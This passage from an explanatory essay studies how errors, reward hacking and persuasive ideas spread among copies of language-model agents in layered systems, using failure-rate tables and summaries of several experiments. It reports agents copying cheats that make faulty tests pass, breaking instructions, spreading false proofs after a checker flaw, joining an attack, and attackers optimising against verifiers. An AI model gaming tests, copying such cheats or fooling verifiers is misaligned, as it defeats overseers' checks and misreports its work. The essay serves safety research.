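When failures are rare, this is close to bq·f_{d−1}, so each level multiplies the failure rate by about bq. Errors grow from level to level if bq is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The table shows the results for ten answers per reader when one copy in a thousand fails at the bottom level.

| Level | Failure rate if q = 0.2 | Failure rate if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
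| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 84% | 0.000003% |

In the first case, the failure rate roughly doubles at each level until it settles at about 84%. In the second, it halves at each level. A fourfold difference in how easily copies corrupt one another is therefore enough to make a group with many levels likely to fail instead of almost certainly safe.

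Splitting questions more finely makes the answers shorter, which leaves less room for anything persuasive and should lower q. But a copy that reads more answers has more chances to be misled. For errors to die out, q has to be below 10% with ten subquestions per question, and below about 6% with 16.

A check on the answers can also help. If it stops a share v of the bad answers before anyone reads them, each level multiplies the failure rate by about bq(1 − v). With b = 10 and q = 0.2, the check has to stop more than half of the bad answers for the failure rate to fall with each level.

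Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, proved a similar result for agents that write code. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In their model, each agent sees k programs that passed the tests in the previous round, some of which may have passed by cheating. When cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing programs by about:

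R = ka/u

Here, a is the probability that an agent produces a cheat after seeing exactly one cheat among the k examples, and u is the probability that it passes after seeing none. If k is 5, a is 5% and u is 50%, R is 0.5 and cheating dies out. If a harder task lowers u to 10%, R is 2.5 and cheating grows, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

### When every reader has the same weakness

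Both models assume independence, which is questionable when all the readers are copies. A q of 5% could mean that every bad answer has a 5% chance of corrupting each reader, or that one bad answer in twenty corrupts every copy that reads it and the rest corrupt none.

These two groups have the same average but behave very differently. In a group five levels deep with 100,000 copies at the bottom, a failure rate of one in a thousand means that about 100 of those copies give bad answers. If a bad answer has a 5% chance of corrupting the copy that reads it at each level, the copy at the top fails about 0.003% of the time.

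If one in twenty answers corrupts every copy that reads it, about five of the 100 will do so. Suppose a copy corrupted by such an answer passes on another like it. One such answer is then enough to corrupt the top copy, which fails 99.3% of the time. A developer who measured only the average value of q would expect errors to die out in both groups.

A group can arrive at answers that corrupt every copy even without an attacker searching for them. Only answers that persuade their readers get passed on beyond one level, so the bad answers that survive to the higher levels will tend to be the more persuasive ones. Christiano called this "memetic" selection among patterns that spread through the group, and listed it among the pressures that worried him.

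In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread among language models this way. They had a language model write variations of a message, kept the ones that spread best, and repeated the process. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, and each conversation was lost afterwards, so an idea could survive only if an agent saved it in a file. Some ideas survived ten such meetings. Agents often changed the content by rewording it, but the altered versions could spread just as well. If an idea passes to a new agent with probability p, it tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others. This is the same threshold as bq = 1.

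Most of their other results were reassuring. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, frontier models tended to be more resistant, and adding a short warning to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. They concluded that the risk was real but currently limited. But a warning about self-spreading ideas may not protect against an ordinary-looking mistake in an answer, which is closer to what a group of copies would pass around.

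The experiments in *Thought Virus* planted a subtle bias in one agent of each six-agent network. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted throughout the network.

Hu and colleagues found something closer to Christiano's concern. They trained small models that learned to cheat on programming tests, then showed those models' programs to other models. In one set of experiments, agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from the programs of the agents before them, after the original cheater was no longer present. On hard tasks, cheating became more common along the chain. Comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive, although nobody had asked the agents to improve them.

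### An experiment with 20,000 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment. Most experiments, including all those on large networks, used only gpt-5.6-luna, so their agents were copies of the same model.

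Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

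| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from experiments with somewhat different designs, but the effect of an accepted cheat is very large. If q is around 0.9, errors grow once each agent reads the work of two others.

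The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Such a check reduces the spread less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that nobody reads the rejected answers. Vaid proposed testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents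 followed the rule.

Cheating could also become common without spreading from one agent to another. When single agents read that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team record and did not read that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. One sentence in the shared instructions can therefore raise the failure rate of every copy at once.

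Models differed widely in how often they copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments with a different cheat, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 52% of the time after seeing three examples and 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 almost never copied it on its first attempt. A model's resistance to one kind of bad answer may therefore be weak evidence of its resistance to another.

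All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating can also start without being planted. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and within 27 minutes false solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents checked the false solutions, warned their peers and refused to continue, without human prompting.

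Agents have also joined in harmful behaviour outside experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR describes agents that came across an unauthorised message board and then joined the attack.

### Why a cheat is different from an attack

Hu and colleagues point out that most research on failures spreading between agents starts with content that an attacker supplies, whereas the cheating they studied came from training. This matters for judging a group's security because a cheat spreads by being useful to the agent that copies it. In Vaid's experiments, no honest program could pass every test, so only cheating could get a program accepted.

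An attack doesn't have to be useful to the copies that read it. The attacker can aim for any kind of harm and adjust the attack until it exploits a weakness of one particular model. The 94% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an attack would pass from one copy to another. An average input might spread much less easily, and an optimized attack might spread more easily.

The remedies may also differ. The cheating agents broke a rule in their instructions, so better training in following rules could make them stop. That training would help less if an argument convinced all the copies that they were already following the rules.

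Checks by other agents have the same problem. Hu and colleagues found that separate AI verifiers blocked most cheats, but even the best ones rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when shown that the program had passed the original, flawed test. An adaptive attacker would also optimize against the verifier.

### Simple pieces that cannot conspire

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has proposed a stricter condition for dividing a system into pieces, speaking only for himself. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe by analysing how it works, instead of waiting for it to fail in tests. The researcher describes this as taking a "big, terrifying object" and breaking it into pieces that can't conspire against you.

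Small pieces can still form an unsafe group. A single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone, but a neural network can be deceptive because of how its neurons interact. So the researcher wants each piece to be both simple and independent of the others. Many of ARC's methods express an estimate as a sum of terms, where knowing one term gives no reason to change a guess about another.

Independence matters because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose an estimate is the sum of a million terms, each of which is too high or too low by 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total will typically be off by about 1,000. If they all go the same way, the total will be off by a million, even though each error is still only 1.

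Meta-execution makes the pieces simple but not independent. The copies have the same weights, work on parts of the same message and read one another's answers. They can in effect conspire without intending any harm if one flaw pushes many of their answers in the same direction. An attacker can look for an input that causes this.

The self-correcting program for 7x mod 101 avoided this problem even though its copies were identical, because each one received a random number and none read another's answer. Meta-execution can't isolate its copies this way, because they have to exchange answers.
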